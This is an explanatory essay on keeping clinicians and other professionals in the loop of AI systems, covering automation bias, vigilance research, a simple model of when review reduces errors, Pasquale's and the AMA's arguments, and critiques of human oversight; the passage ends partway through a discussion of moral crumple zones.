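# Keeping human professionals in the loop of AI systems: monitoring, data quality and error reporting

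## What a professional in the loop is asked to do

A professional in the loop is a trained person who must review, or can change, an AI system's output before or after it takes effect. Examples include a radiologist reading a scan that software has already marked up, a social worker who sees a computed risk score next to a family's file, and a programmer deciding whether to keep code that an AI agent wrote. In medicine and social work, this person usually works at the point of contact, where the output is applied to a patient, client or citizen. Some laws make the role compulsory. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes that duty as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate.

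People disagree about whether keeping professionals in the loop works. Some want to keep them there because they notice things that software misses. Others agree that AI errors need a safeguard but doubt that a single clinician or caseworker can be one on a busy day. A third group would remove the professional wherever AI does better alone. All three groups make assumptions about what the professional does, so it helps to follow one case from start to finish.

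### One alert, from the bedside to the incident form

Hospitals use AI software to flag patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) lists such flags among the outputs that clinicians now accept, reject or revise, and calls the clinician who does so the "final filter". The case below is hypothetical.

A nurse counts a patient's breaths and types 28 a minute into the electronic record, but the true figure is 18. The software combines this number with the patient's pulse, temperature and last blood test, calculates a risk above the hospital's threshold and alerts the doctor on duty. The doctor can follow the alert, which means more tests and probably antibiotics, or dismiss it. She walks to the bed, finds the patient comfortable and breathing normally, and dismisses the alert. A professional's decision not to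 follow an AI output is called an override. The patient goes home two days later. The episode was a near miss, which is an error that someone caught or that happened to do no harm.

Whether anyone learns from the mistake depends on what the doctor does in the next five minutes. If she corrects the figure and fills in an incident form, the hospital's safety staff can find out whether other wards have the same trouble. If she goes straight to her next patient, the log will show one dismissed alert among hundreds, and nobody reading it later can tell her careful override from an alert that a tired colleague clicked away. If the nurse had made the opposite mistake and typed 18 for a man breathing 28 times a minute, the risk might have stayed under the threshold, and the doctor would have had no alert to review.

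The night's work contains three jobs, which tend to run together in talk about "oversight":

- monitoring effects, which means watching what the output does to the patient and stepping in when it is wrong;
- ensuring data quality, which means keeping the information that goes into the system, and the record of what came of it, accurate;
- reporting errors, which means telling the people who can change the system.

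Gaube and colleagues split monitoring into having the right information, noticing it and reading it correctly, and add that the person also needs the authority, skill and time to intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats these conditions as part of how an organisation designs the job. Under its principles, training should include cases where the answer is known to be wrong, and overriding the system should not harm a professional's career, even when there are throughput targets. A doctor who knows that her manager counts minutes per alert is in a weak position to override the system, whatever the written policy. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight effective where human involvement has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for instance by preventing harm.

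Data quality gets less attention, perhaps because much of the work looks clerical. But a figure that a nurse enters can set off an alert and then stay in the patient's record, which a developer may later use to test or retrain the software. The same record shows when a doctor dismisses an alert. If the developer counts every dismissed alert as a false alarm, the count will include alerts that were dismissed hastily.

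Reporting matters because the doctor cannot repair the software herself. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist finds that the tool's output is wrong, judges it a risk to the patient and changes the radiology report. That change alone would protect one patient but leave the fault in place. A clinical safety officer then looks for a pattern across cases, a committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected uses and reports to the vendor. Such reports feed post-market surveillance, the collection of evidence on a product's faults and harms after it has gone into use.

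### Approving, watching and reviewing

The phrase "in the loop" covers arrangements that give the professional very different powers.

In the strictest version of the role, the professional approves each decision before it takes effect. This is how people usually picture the role. She can stop an error before it reaches anyone, but she has to spend time on every case, including the great majority where the system was right.

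In a looser arrangement, often called "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and intervenes only when necessary. An automated insulin pump supervised by a clinician would be an example. The work is lighter, but the person has to notice problems in time without an on-screen prompt to respond to.

Some professionals are further removed from individual decisions and review the system's overall performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this role "over-the-loop" and points out that it needs a record of actions, not of predictions. In the sepsis case, that means recording the treatment each patient got as well as the risk score. The reviewer can see problems that no bedside doctor can, such as the system doing worse for one group of patients or drifting over several months. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and separate it from real-time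 oversight of single outputs. They add a compliance layer, where an officer enforces rules and contracts, for instance by using patients' reports to order retraining.

Retrospective review falls somewhere between these arrangements. A professional checks the AI's decisions after they have taken effect. For example, a doctor may review every prescription a system issued yesterday, or a sample of last month's. She judges individual cases, as an approver would, but some patients will already have taken the medication.

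One person can hold several of these positions. The radiologist in the head-scan example uses the tool, oversees it and reports on it. We therefore learn little from a promise that "a clinician is in the loop" until we know which loop she is in and whether she has the means to act.

### Automation bias

Long before hospitals bought AI, psychologists studied people who supervised machines, mostly in aviation. They found that people tend to accept an automated output with less checking than it needs, a tendency now called automation bias. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, did much of the early work. Her final report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without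 checking it, or despite other evidence against it.

Her first experiment separated these errors from ordinary inattention. Eighty students tracked a target, followed a map and watched gauges in a simplified flying task. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could fail but the gauges never would. The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without an aid missed 0.18. The aid also gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted on six other occasions, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

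The aided students gave about 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84 without the aid, so it was worth having even though it made them worse at catching the errors they were there to catch. They missed its failures even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, so telling people that a system makes mistakes is evidently not enough to ensure they catch them.

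The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals, and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it. It links the bias to automation complacency, a related problem in which people monitor a machine poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) reports that complacency among clinicians is worst when a system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. These conditions are fairly normal in a hospital with good software.

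### Vigilance when errors are rare

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). His laboratory studies, which he began to publish in 1948, showed that people detect fewer brief signals the longer they watch, with a robust decline after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a rest, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

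Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines during a long watch. Signal detection theory, the standard framework here, distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a signal from its background, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a signal. A person with a stricter criterion misses more signals but also raises fewer false alarms. Klein and Feltmate trace studies on both sides back to 1963, and they also take seriously a simpler explanation, that people stop looking.

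Rarity itself affects what people report. In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. The larger disk appeared on between 2% and 36% of trials. When it appeared more often, people were more likely to detect it, but also more likely to report it when it was not there.

Unlike someone watching a radar screen, a doctor checking an AI output can keep a scan in view until she moves on, but rarity still makes targets easier to miss. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) summarises a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when targets were present half the time, 16% when they were present 10% of the time, and 30% when they were present 1% of the time. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell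 and Wolfe (2013) tested experts at work by adding 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's breast screening over nine months, slowly enough not to make cancer noticeably more common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in the daily routine, where almost every scan is clear, than when six radiologists later read all 100 scans together. North American screening finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016).

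The rare targets in these studies were tumours or odd shapes, not machine errors, so applying the result to AI review is an inference. It is a natural inference, and a troubling one for anyone who relies on a human check, because as the AI improves, its errors become rarer and the checker may find a smaller share of them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result from 36 people working with a coding agent. They readily spotted faulty code when a test visibly failed, but often missed defects that gave no such signal, while feeling confident about their work. The paper also cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation": automating routine work leaves people to supervise while depriving them of the experience they need to intervene well. Losing an ability by letting a machine exercise it is now called deskilling.

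### The arithmetic of review

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to oversight, with inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signals. Seen this way, a reviewer can fail by letting a wrong output through or by "correcting" a right one. Three numbers are enough for a simple model:

- *e*, the AI's error rate;
- *c*, the catch rate, or the share of wrong outputs that the professional notices and corrects;
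- *f*, the false override rate, or the share of right outputs that the professional wrongly changes.

The errors that remain after review are the ones she missed plus the ones she added:

remaining error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a professional reviewing an AI's outputs corrects 40% of the wrong ones and introduces errors into 3% of the right ones. If the AI is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, she corrects 80 and leaves 120. She also introduces errors into 24 of the 800 right outputs. That leaves 144 errors, so her review lowers the error rate from 20% to 14.4%.

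If the same professional, with her skill unchanged, reviews 1,000 outputs from a better system that errs in 5% of cases, she corrects 20 of the 50 wrong outputs and leaves 30. She also spoils 3% of the 950 right outputs, which is 28.5. The error rate after her review is 5.85%, higher than the 5% without it.

Review reduces the number of errors only if *ec*, the errors removed, is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, the errors added. This happens when the AI's error rate *e* is above *f*/(*c* + *f*), which here is 0.03/0.43, or about 7%. Below that rate, review adds more errors than it removes. The break-even rate depends only on the ratio of *c* to *f*, so a reviewer who rarely changes correct outputs to wrong ones can be useful even if she catches few errors.

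The model holds *c* and *f* fixed, but research on rarity suggests that they change with how common errors are. In the field experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms as targets became more common. By the same pattern, a professional checking a very accurate AI may catch a smaller share of its errors but also wrongly override it less often. If at a 5% error rate her catch rate fell to 25% and her false overrides to 1%, the remaining error rate would be 4.7%, a slight improvement. If her catch rate fell to 20% and false overrides stayed at 3%, it would be 6.85%. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires measuring both rates at the system's actual error rate. Adding reviewers may not help either. Pooling several people's judgments mostly reduced errors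 in that experiment, but it increased misses when targets were rare and a typical person missed more than half of them.

Some errors also do more harm than others. In the 5% example, the professional removes 20 errors per 1,000 cases and adds 28.5, so her review does more good than harm if the errors she removes are, on average, more than about 1.4 times as harmful as those she adds. This may well be true for sepsis if she mostly catches patients whom the software wrongly passed as safe, and her own mistakes mostly lead to unneeded antibiotics. If her mistakes consist of dismissing true alerts, the review does more harm than good.

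Review also takes the doctor's time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for when to review entries, such as amounts, that software reads from documents. Let *e* be the chance that an entry is wrong before review, *r* the chance that it is still wrong afterwards, *L* the loss from an error and *k* the cost of a review. The expected loss is *eL* without review and *k* + *rL* with it, so review is worthwhile only when *e* is greater than *r* + *k*/*L*. With the invented figures for the weaker system, 20% before review and 14.4% after, the loss from an error must be more than about 18 times the cost of a review. The paper concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every kind of entry. A hospital that followed its rule would send the doctor a doubtful sepsis alert but let an equally doubtful appointment reminder go out without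 review.

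## The case for keeping professionals at the point of contact

Calculations about review cover only the professional's role in catching errors. People who want to keep her at the point of contact also value her for other reasons, including what she knows about her clients and her profession's influence over its field.

In *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from his 2020 book, law professor Frank Pasquale proposes four rules to improve on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. His rules apply to the people who build robots, rather than to the robots themselves as Asimov's did. The first is that robotic systems and AI should complement professionals, not replace them. The fourth requires every system to indicate who created, controls and owns it, so that a person is always accountable for what it does.

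An example Pasquale gave the podcaster Luke Robert Mason, in *New Laws of Robotics w/ Frank Pasquale*, best shows what he means by "complement". Companies that sold anaesthesia machines at first meant to replace anaesthetists, but found it very hard to get regulatory approval. Pasquale describes two alternatives. One anaesthetist can monitor several machines, or the machines' routines can act as extra safeguards while she does the work herself. Either way, he argues, her labour becomes more valuable. So his rule does not require a professional to approve every output. An anaesthetist watching several machines is "on the loop", and the research on vigilance suggests she might be slow to notice a fault in one of them.

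### What professionals contribute

Developers need people who know the field to tell them when a tool is wrong. When Pasquale tried an online program for writing wills, he noticed that it assumed the will decided who received a certain class of assets, when a separate form does. People in legal technology thanked him for such criticisms and said they would improve the next version. He recognises that this is awkward for his argument, because experts whose every correction ends up in the software are helping to build their own replacement. He replies that some questions, such as how to handle a complicated trust, have no clear answer to build in, and that someone then has to guide the client through the uncertainty.

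He also wants professionals to check whether products work at all, and to protect patients and clients from "snake oil". In an essay on the website Robohub, *Automation should complement professional expertise, not replace it* (2016), he cites firms that claimed their software could help detect skin cancer from photographs of moles. In that case, however, a regulator intervened rather than doctors. The US Federal Trade Commission found the evidence insufficient and reached settlements that barred the firms from making such claims without clinical tests.

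Someone must also decide what it means for an AI system to be "working". Pasquale told Mason about lending apps whose makers judge a loan by whether the borrower repays it. Repayment figures don't show whether the borrower used wages, took out another loan or went without meals. Pain is hard to measure for a similar reason. There are many ways to ask a patient about it, and the quick remedy, opioids, can lead to addiction. Pasquale wants someone who has felt pain to gather and interpret patients' answers.

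In the Robohub essay, Pasquale also asks for powers that go well beyond the override. Ideally, he writes, doctors could inspect the data that goes into their software, restrict the contexts of its use and demand outputs that avoid "disparate impacts", meaning unequal effects on different groups of people. The doctor in the sepsis case could only dismiss the alert, and in the head-scan example it was a committee that restricted the tool. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 85% of doctors wanted to be consulted or directly involved in decisions about adopting AI. To encourage software that a doctor can question, Pasquale and the law professor Barbara Evans propose that makers of software that gives bare recommendations should be more exposed to lawsuits than makers of software that explains its reasons to the doctor.

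Another argument is that good work involves more than recognising patterns. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ben Shneiderman replies in *Humanizing Automation*, his review of Pasquale's book in Issues in Science and Technology, that radiologists do much more than search for tumours. That is a good reason to keep employing radiologists, but a weaker reason to have them check the software's search for tumours, which is the part of the job Hinton was talking about.

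Pasquale goes further in an interview with Lawrence Joseph for the magazine *Commonweal*. He argues that a machine would have no legitimate authority to sentence people, however consistent its sentences, because it would not understand what the punishment meant to them. He also argues that looking after people only counts as care if the carer could have chosen to abandon it.

### The distribution of power

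Pasquale also defends professions as a way to spread power. At their best, he told Joseph, they "distribute power over a sector to labor", so that investors and politicians do not run it alone. Building a robot doctor takes immense amounts of data and money, which few firms have. If robot doctors become the goal, those firms will have an outsized say in the future of medicine. More developers can build tools that assist doctors and nurses, and these developers are more likely to treat experts in the field as partners than as subordinates. He expects the same in teaching, journalism, law and finance.

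Unlike most arguments in this debate, this one does not depend on how accurate the AI is. Its weakest step is the inference that assistive tools will come from many developers. A tool that only advises doctors may still run on a general model from one of a handful of companies. In the American Medical Association's survey, 81% of doctors used AI in their work, most often to summarise research and write up care. A company whose model summarises research for a large share of a country's doctors has considerable influence over medicine, even if it has replaced none of them.

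The argument also assumes that professionals have power, which a doctor under pressure to clear alerts quickly may not. Shneiderman admires Pasquale's book but complains that its principles are "insubstantial weapons" against some of the most profitable companies in history. He wants to know which government agencies would act, and with what deadlines and penalties.

Pasquale is also wary of meta-expertise, the idea that people skilled in code and statistics can judge the value of what every other expert does. Someone would then have to judge the meta-experts. He does want professionals to learn from their data. Some studies purport to show that judges pass lighter sentences after lunch than before it, and he suggests warning the judges or giving them a snack rather than having software calculate the sentence. He concedes that matters would become more complicated if the pattern continued.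 It could easily continue, since a warning did little for the students in Skitka's flying task.

### What Pasquale leaves to machines

Pasquale would let machines take over dangerous or degrading work, provided that the people now doing it are fairly paid and get help moving into other roles. Robotic meatcutters make sense to him, but he is hesitant about robotic day care. He distinguishes work that machines should take over from meaningful work, which he considers important to people's self-worth and to how communities govern themselves. He therefore argues that technology should complement workers in jobs that "are, or ought to be, fulfilling vocations".

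The phrase "ought to be" extends the rule beyond the established professions. Pasquale told Mason that caregiving is some of the most important work there is. He would like care workers to have technology within 10 to 15 years that lightens the most burdensome parts of their job, and to help improve that technology through reports and post-market surveillance. He also warns his students that if software could fully predict their daily routine, someone will probably automate it.

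These two tests can conflict within a single job. Medicine is a vocation, but repeatedly renewing the same blood pressure prescription is close to pure routine, and few doctors would call it fulfilling. Pasquale's rule protects the doctor but doesn't settle whether she must keep that task. He also says he cannot predict whether robots will run most classrooms in 50 to 70 years, but that getting there would involve a great deal of surveillance by firms he does not currently consider very responsible.

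### The position of the doctors' associations

The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that AI assists people. At its annual meeting in June 2026, delegates adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, according to the American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. The detailed policy is less absolute. As Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports, the delegates told the AMA to press for laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous AI, including AI that diagnoses or prescribes. Among other conditions, such tools would have to:

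- work as part of the physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician;
- respect the continuity of a patient's care;
- have transparent, auditable data to show that they are safe and effective;
- comply with relevant rules, including those on liability and documentation.

Under these terms, a doctor could use an autonomous tool on her patients, but patients could not use it directly.

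The AMA is stricter about insurers' use of AI. It opposes replacing a doctor's review of coverage decisions with autonomous or semi-autonomous AI. It also wants insurers' tools audited at least once a year, and again after any material change to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. An insurer saves money when it refuses to pay for treatment, so the reviewing doctor protects patients from the insurer's financial interests as well as the tool's mistakes.

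In August, the AMA set out a longer-term view in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). The AMA says its aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today". Some work could move to other staff, to patients or to technology, with physicians helping to decide which. Physicians would remain responsible for clinical judgment, for stepping in when technology fails a patient, and for preserving the independent expertise that oversight requires. That last duty responds to a worry about losing skills, which 88% of the doctors in the AMA's survey shared.

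The same month, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, responded to *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a *JAMA* essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues that predicts AI alone will provide better care than physicians who use it. Whyte told Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that physicians "have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also said that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he objects that many of the studies in the essay are simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that some do not support its thesis. He also cites a February 2026 study in *Nature*, in which most patients could not communicate with language models well enough to benefit from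 the information the models could provide.

These are fair criticisms of the current evidence. Better trials and better chatbots could resolve them, but would not refute the claim that medicine is more than testing.

The AMA has since moved towards making oversight depend on evidence. On 13 October it published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, by Kallur, quotes its central principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", with authority and oversight able to change as the evidence does. Health-care providers would define what the AI may do and what human or institutional oversight it needs. This would allow arrangements in which doctors do not see every case, which is hard to reconcile with the June demand that a treating physician direct every such tool. KFF's *Rules Governing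 Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) notes that the framework is voluntary and sets no requirements for doctors or developers.

The AMA took up liability in November. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that it will seek laws protecting doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. It also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. These changes would make it safer for a doctor to override a system she believes is wrong, but they would also protect her when the system was right. They are hard to reconcile with Whyte's remark to Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability", because if accountability is a reason to keep the doctor, she cannot pass on too much of it.

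In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's medical licensing board to preserve physician oversight in the state's trial of AI prescription renewals. The college represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians, related specialists and medical students. Its view is similar to the AMA's policy from the same month.

### If the AI made fewer errors

If review does more harm than good, as in the earlier hypothetical example of the better system, any argument that relies on professionals to catch errors fails. That includes Whyte's statement to Fortune that patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack appropriate physician oversight. The worry about deskilling would also change, because doctors would still need their skills when the system is down, but no longer to check its ordinary work.

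The argument about correcting developers still partly holds. Professionals would have fewer mistakes to report, but an error rate means little until someone has decided what counts as an error, as the lending apps show. People who deal with borrowers or patients are well placed to notice what a measure leaves out, but a panel of them could do this from a sample of cases, without reviewing every output. The panel could also hold the power to inspect a tool's inputs and restrict its use. That power matters even for a very accurate system, because a low average error rate can hide a high one in a small group of patients.

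The argument from human contact holds where people value the contact itself. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) expects AI to become able to make sense of messy real cases, a task that many doctors thought would remain human. He still thinks patients will value much of what physicians bring besides diagnosis and the choice of treatment. This is a reason to have a person in the room, but that person need not review the AI. A nurse could sit with a frightened patient and explain a treatment plan that software had chosen. Pasquale's point about judges goes further because it requires a human to make the decision. It may extend to a social worker deciding whether to take a child from a family, but it is much less convincing for the choice of an antibiotic.

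The argument from power still holds, but in the example, keeping the reviewer leads to 8.5 extra errors per 1,000 patients. A supporter could accept those errors, or could look for ways to give a profession power without having one of its members review every output before it reaches a patient. Doctors could sit on the committee that buys and restricts the tools, have access to the logs and be able to suspend a system. The powers in Pasquale's Robohub essay look more like these than like case-by-case approval. The AMA's case against automated insurance denials also holds, because a more accurate tool would still belong to a company that gains by refusing to pay.

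### Income and access

One objection is that professions also protect their own income. A licence keeps out incompetent people, but it also limits competition. A rule that every AI output needs a licensed reviewer guarantees work for licence holders. The American Medical Association (AMA) has an interest here. Its *John Whyte, MD, MPH, on burnout, AI and the future* lists "scope creep", meaning the spread of doctors' tasks to other health workers, alongside AI governance among the biggest issues facing medicine. When AMA delegates asked for a study of licences for AI, they wanted it to cover the effect on the profession as well as on the patient-physician relationship.

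Professions also compete with one another. The AMA, which maintains the codes that US providers use to bill for care, has proposed a way for hospitals to charge for analyses that an algorithm produces without a physician at the point of care. According to the National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*, nursing organisations object that the proposal would create a route to payment for software while bedside nurses still cannot bill in their own right. The proposal complicates the view that doctors simply block machines, and it suggests that a general defence of "professionals" can leave open which profession gets the money and the authority.

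Access is the more serious part of the objection. Utah officials told Fortune that AI prescription renewals could cut costs, prevent lapses in medication and ease the load on rural clinicians. The AMA concedes in *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role* that too many patients have delayed or limited access to appropriate care. For someone who cannot get an appointment, the alternative to AI alone may be no care at all, so comparing AI with a good doctor is of little use to that person.

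Defenders can reply that an argument may be sound even if the people making it benefit from it. There is also self-interest on both sides. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, who runs a company that treats patients online with AI, are two of the *JAMA* essay's authors. Pasquale claims only that professions spread power "at best", which allows that some do not. His version of complementing can also widen access, since an anaesthetist who supervises several machines can treat more patients. The AMA also says new ways of dividing clinical work should improve access.

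This reply answers the charge of greed better than it answers the problem of access. Under the AMA's approach, physicians would lead in deciding which tasks they keep, and patients without a doctor would have to wait for the result. The principle that AI's authority should depend on evidence is fairer, particularly if doctors also had to show, for each task, that their review improves on the AI's work enough to justify the wait.

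## The case that the role shifts blame without making AI safe

Some critics of this role accept that professionals should stay involved, but object to making their review of each output an AI system's main safeguard. They suspect that this arrangement protects the people who build and buy the system more than it protects patients.

*Clinician in the loop* (David Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) describes an endocrinologist examining a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. She judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may get unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the tool then turns out to be right, the delay will have harmed the patient and the doctor may be liable.

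If a doctor follows the tool and orders an unneeded biopsy, it harms the patient, but it looks like caution, so few people would blame her. Overriding the tool takes up her time immediately and could lead to a lawsuit later. Even a doctor who trusts her own judgment therefore has reasons to go along with the tool.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues write that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before acting on them. They call the assumption behind this advice "fragile", because it requires clinicians at the limits of their time and attention to reliably catch the errors of complex software while caring for patients. They add that many tools enter clinical use without a regulator's review. Hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments, and the chatbots that family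 doctors use are often general-purpose products. The clinician serving as the "final filter" may be the first person to check such a tool from outside.

### What a reviewer would need

A commentary by three researchers from Duke Health in the United States and Erasmus MC in the Netherlands sets out when a clinician's judgment can protect patients. As Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises it, she needs:

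- knowledge of the system;
- time to assess its outputs;
- authority to challenge its recommendations;
- a practical ability to intervene.

A thyroid specialist may know very little about the AI tool that reads her patients' scans. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, lists several things a reviewing doctor may not be told, including how uncertain the model is, what data its developers trained it on, how well it works for different groups of patients, and why it made its recommendation. Asking the tool for an explanation may not help, because generative AI can produce fluent explanations that hide factual errors, as *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* warns.

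Doctors' lack of knowledge is central to the law professor Nicholson Price's argument in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025). One of his examples, described in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, is an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays. It did well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray would have had little chance of discovering this. She also could not have looked up whether most tools had been tested on patients like hers, because fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 came with information on the racial make-up of their data.

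Clinicians have little time even in rich hospitals. *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet* by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), says that clinicians in many low-income and middle-income countries have very large patient loads, and that designing oversight around a person who is always available is unrealistic there and possibly dangerous.

A professional can have the authority to intervene but lack the ability. Like the doctor in the sepsis case, the thyroid doctor can reject a flag but probably cannot switch the tool off for the next patient. The compliance guide *The EU AI Act* states that the people who oversee a high-risk system in a hospital need both the authority and the technical means to adapt or deactivate it.

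Price adds that often no suitable reviewer exists. In an interview with Michigan Law, he imagines a tool that can do a task that would otherwise need an ophthalmologist. If an ophthalmologist has to check every answer, the tool is useless in places without one, which is where patients need it most.

Training helps with some of this. Price mentions a University of Michigan programme that teaches clinicians how to use medical AI and what problems to look for, though training does not give them more time. A harder problem is that organisations usually adopt software because it outperforms their staff at some task, and then ask the same staff to check it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%, and asks how often the doctors could tell which of the tool's answers are wrong. The doctors might still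 help if they tend to be right when the tool is wrong, but a hospital would have to measure that rather than assume it from their qualifications.

Even a reviewer who had everything on the Duke and Erasmus MC list would miss some harms. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will not detect harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. In a hypothetical example, a tool misses 2% of cancers in most patients but 6% in older women from one ethnic minority. A doctor who sees only a handful of these women each year could review every scan carefully and never notice the difference.

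### From review to permission

Critics argue that a reviewer who lacks these things can still click "accept" or "reject", but has little basis for rejecting anything, so her review turns into approval. They claim that such a review wastes time and also does harm, because it gives organisations a reason to use systems they should not use.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made this part of the argument about governments before the recent medical articles appeared. Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

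Green finds problems with all three approaches. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Many of these laws also let people ask for a human review after an automated decision, but the harm may already be done by then. The people affected also have to know about the right and be able to use it. Discretion does not help if officials use it badly, and he cites research suggesting that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. None of the policies precisely defines "meaningful" involvement.

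Under some guidance, including the UK Information Commissioner's Office's, a decision may count as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. But agreement rates are a poor test of oversight. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 95% of the time, and a reviewer who rejected one output in 20 at random, without looking at any cases, would have the same agreement rate.

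Green's best example of confused thinking about oversight is a 2016 court case, *State v. Loomis*. Despite its worries about errors and bias, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, when sentencing people, on condition that they used their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to show judges a score that may not change any sentence. If it may change some, the court needed to know whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so, and requiring judges to use their discretion could not establish that.

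Green also describes how agencies benefit from promoting an algorithm but playing down its role when it is criticised. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers receive. The service praises the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when people criticise it, the service calls it merely a "second opinion" that staff must review. The public may find this review reassuring. In-Mind reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human makes it safer. Patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if her approval did not improve it.

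Green says that even perfect oversight would have this drawback. If officials caught every mistake made by a police facial recognition system, it would become harder to argue that the police should not use one at all. This argument will persuade only people who already think the use is unjust. Hardly anyone opposes a sepsis alert in principle, so effective review would be a good reason to use one.

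### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame, even if she had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car protects the driver by crumpling to absorb the force of a crash.

Her first case is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Two workers trying to fix a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water, and the reactor shut down as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and the cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Journalists blamed human error, and a presidential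 commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Yet the plant's filters had been causing trouble for weeks, and its managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

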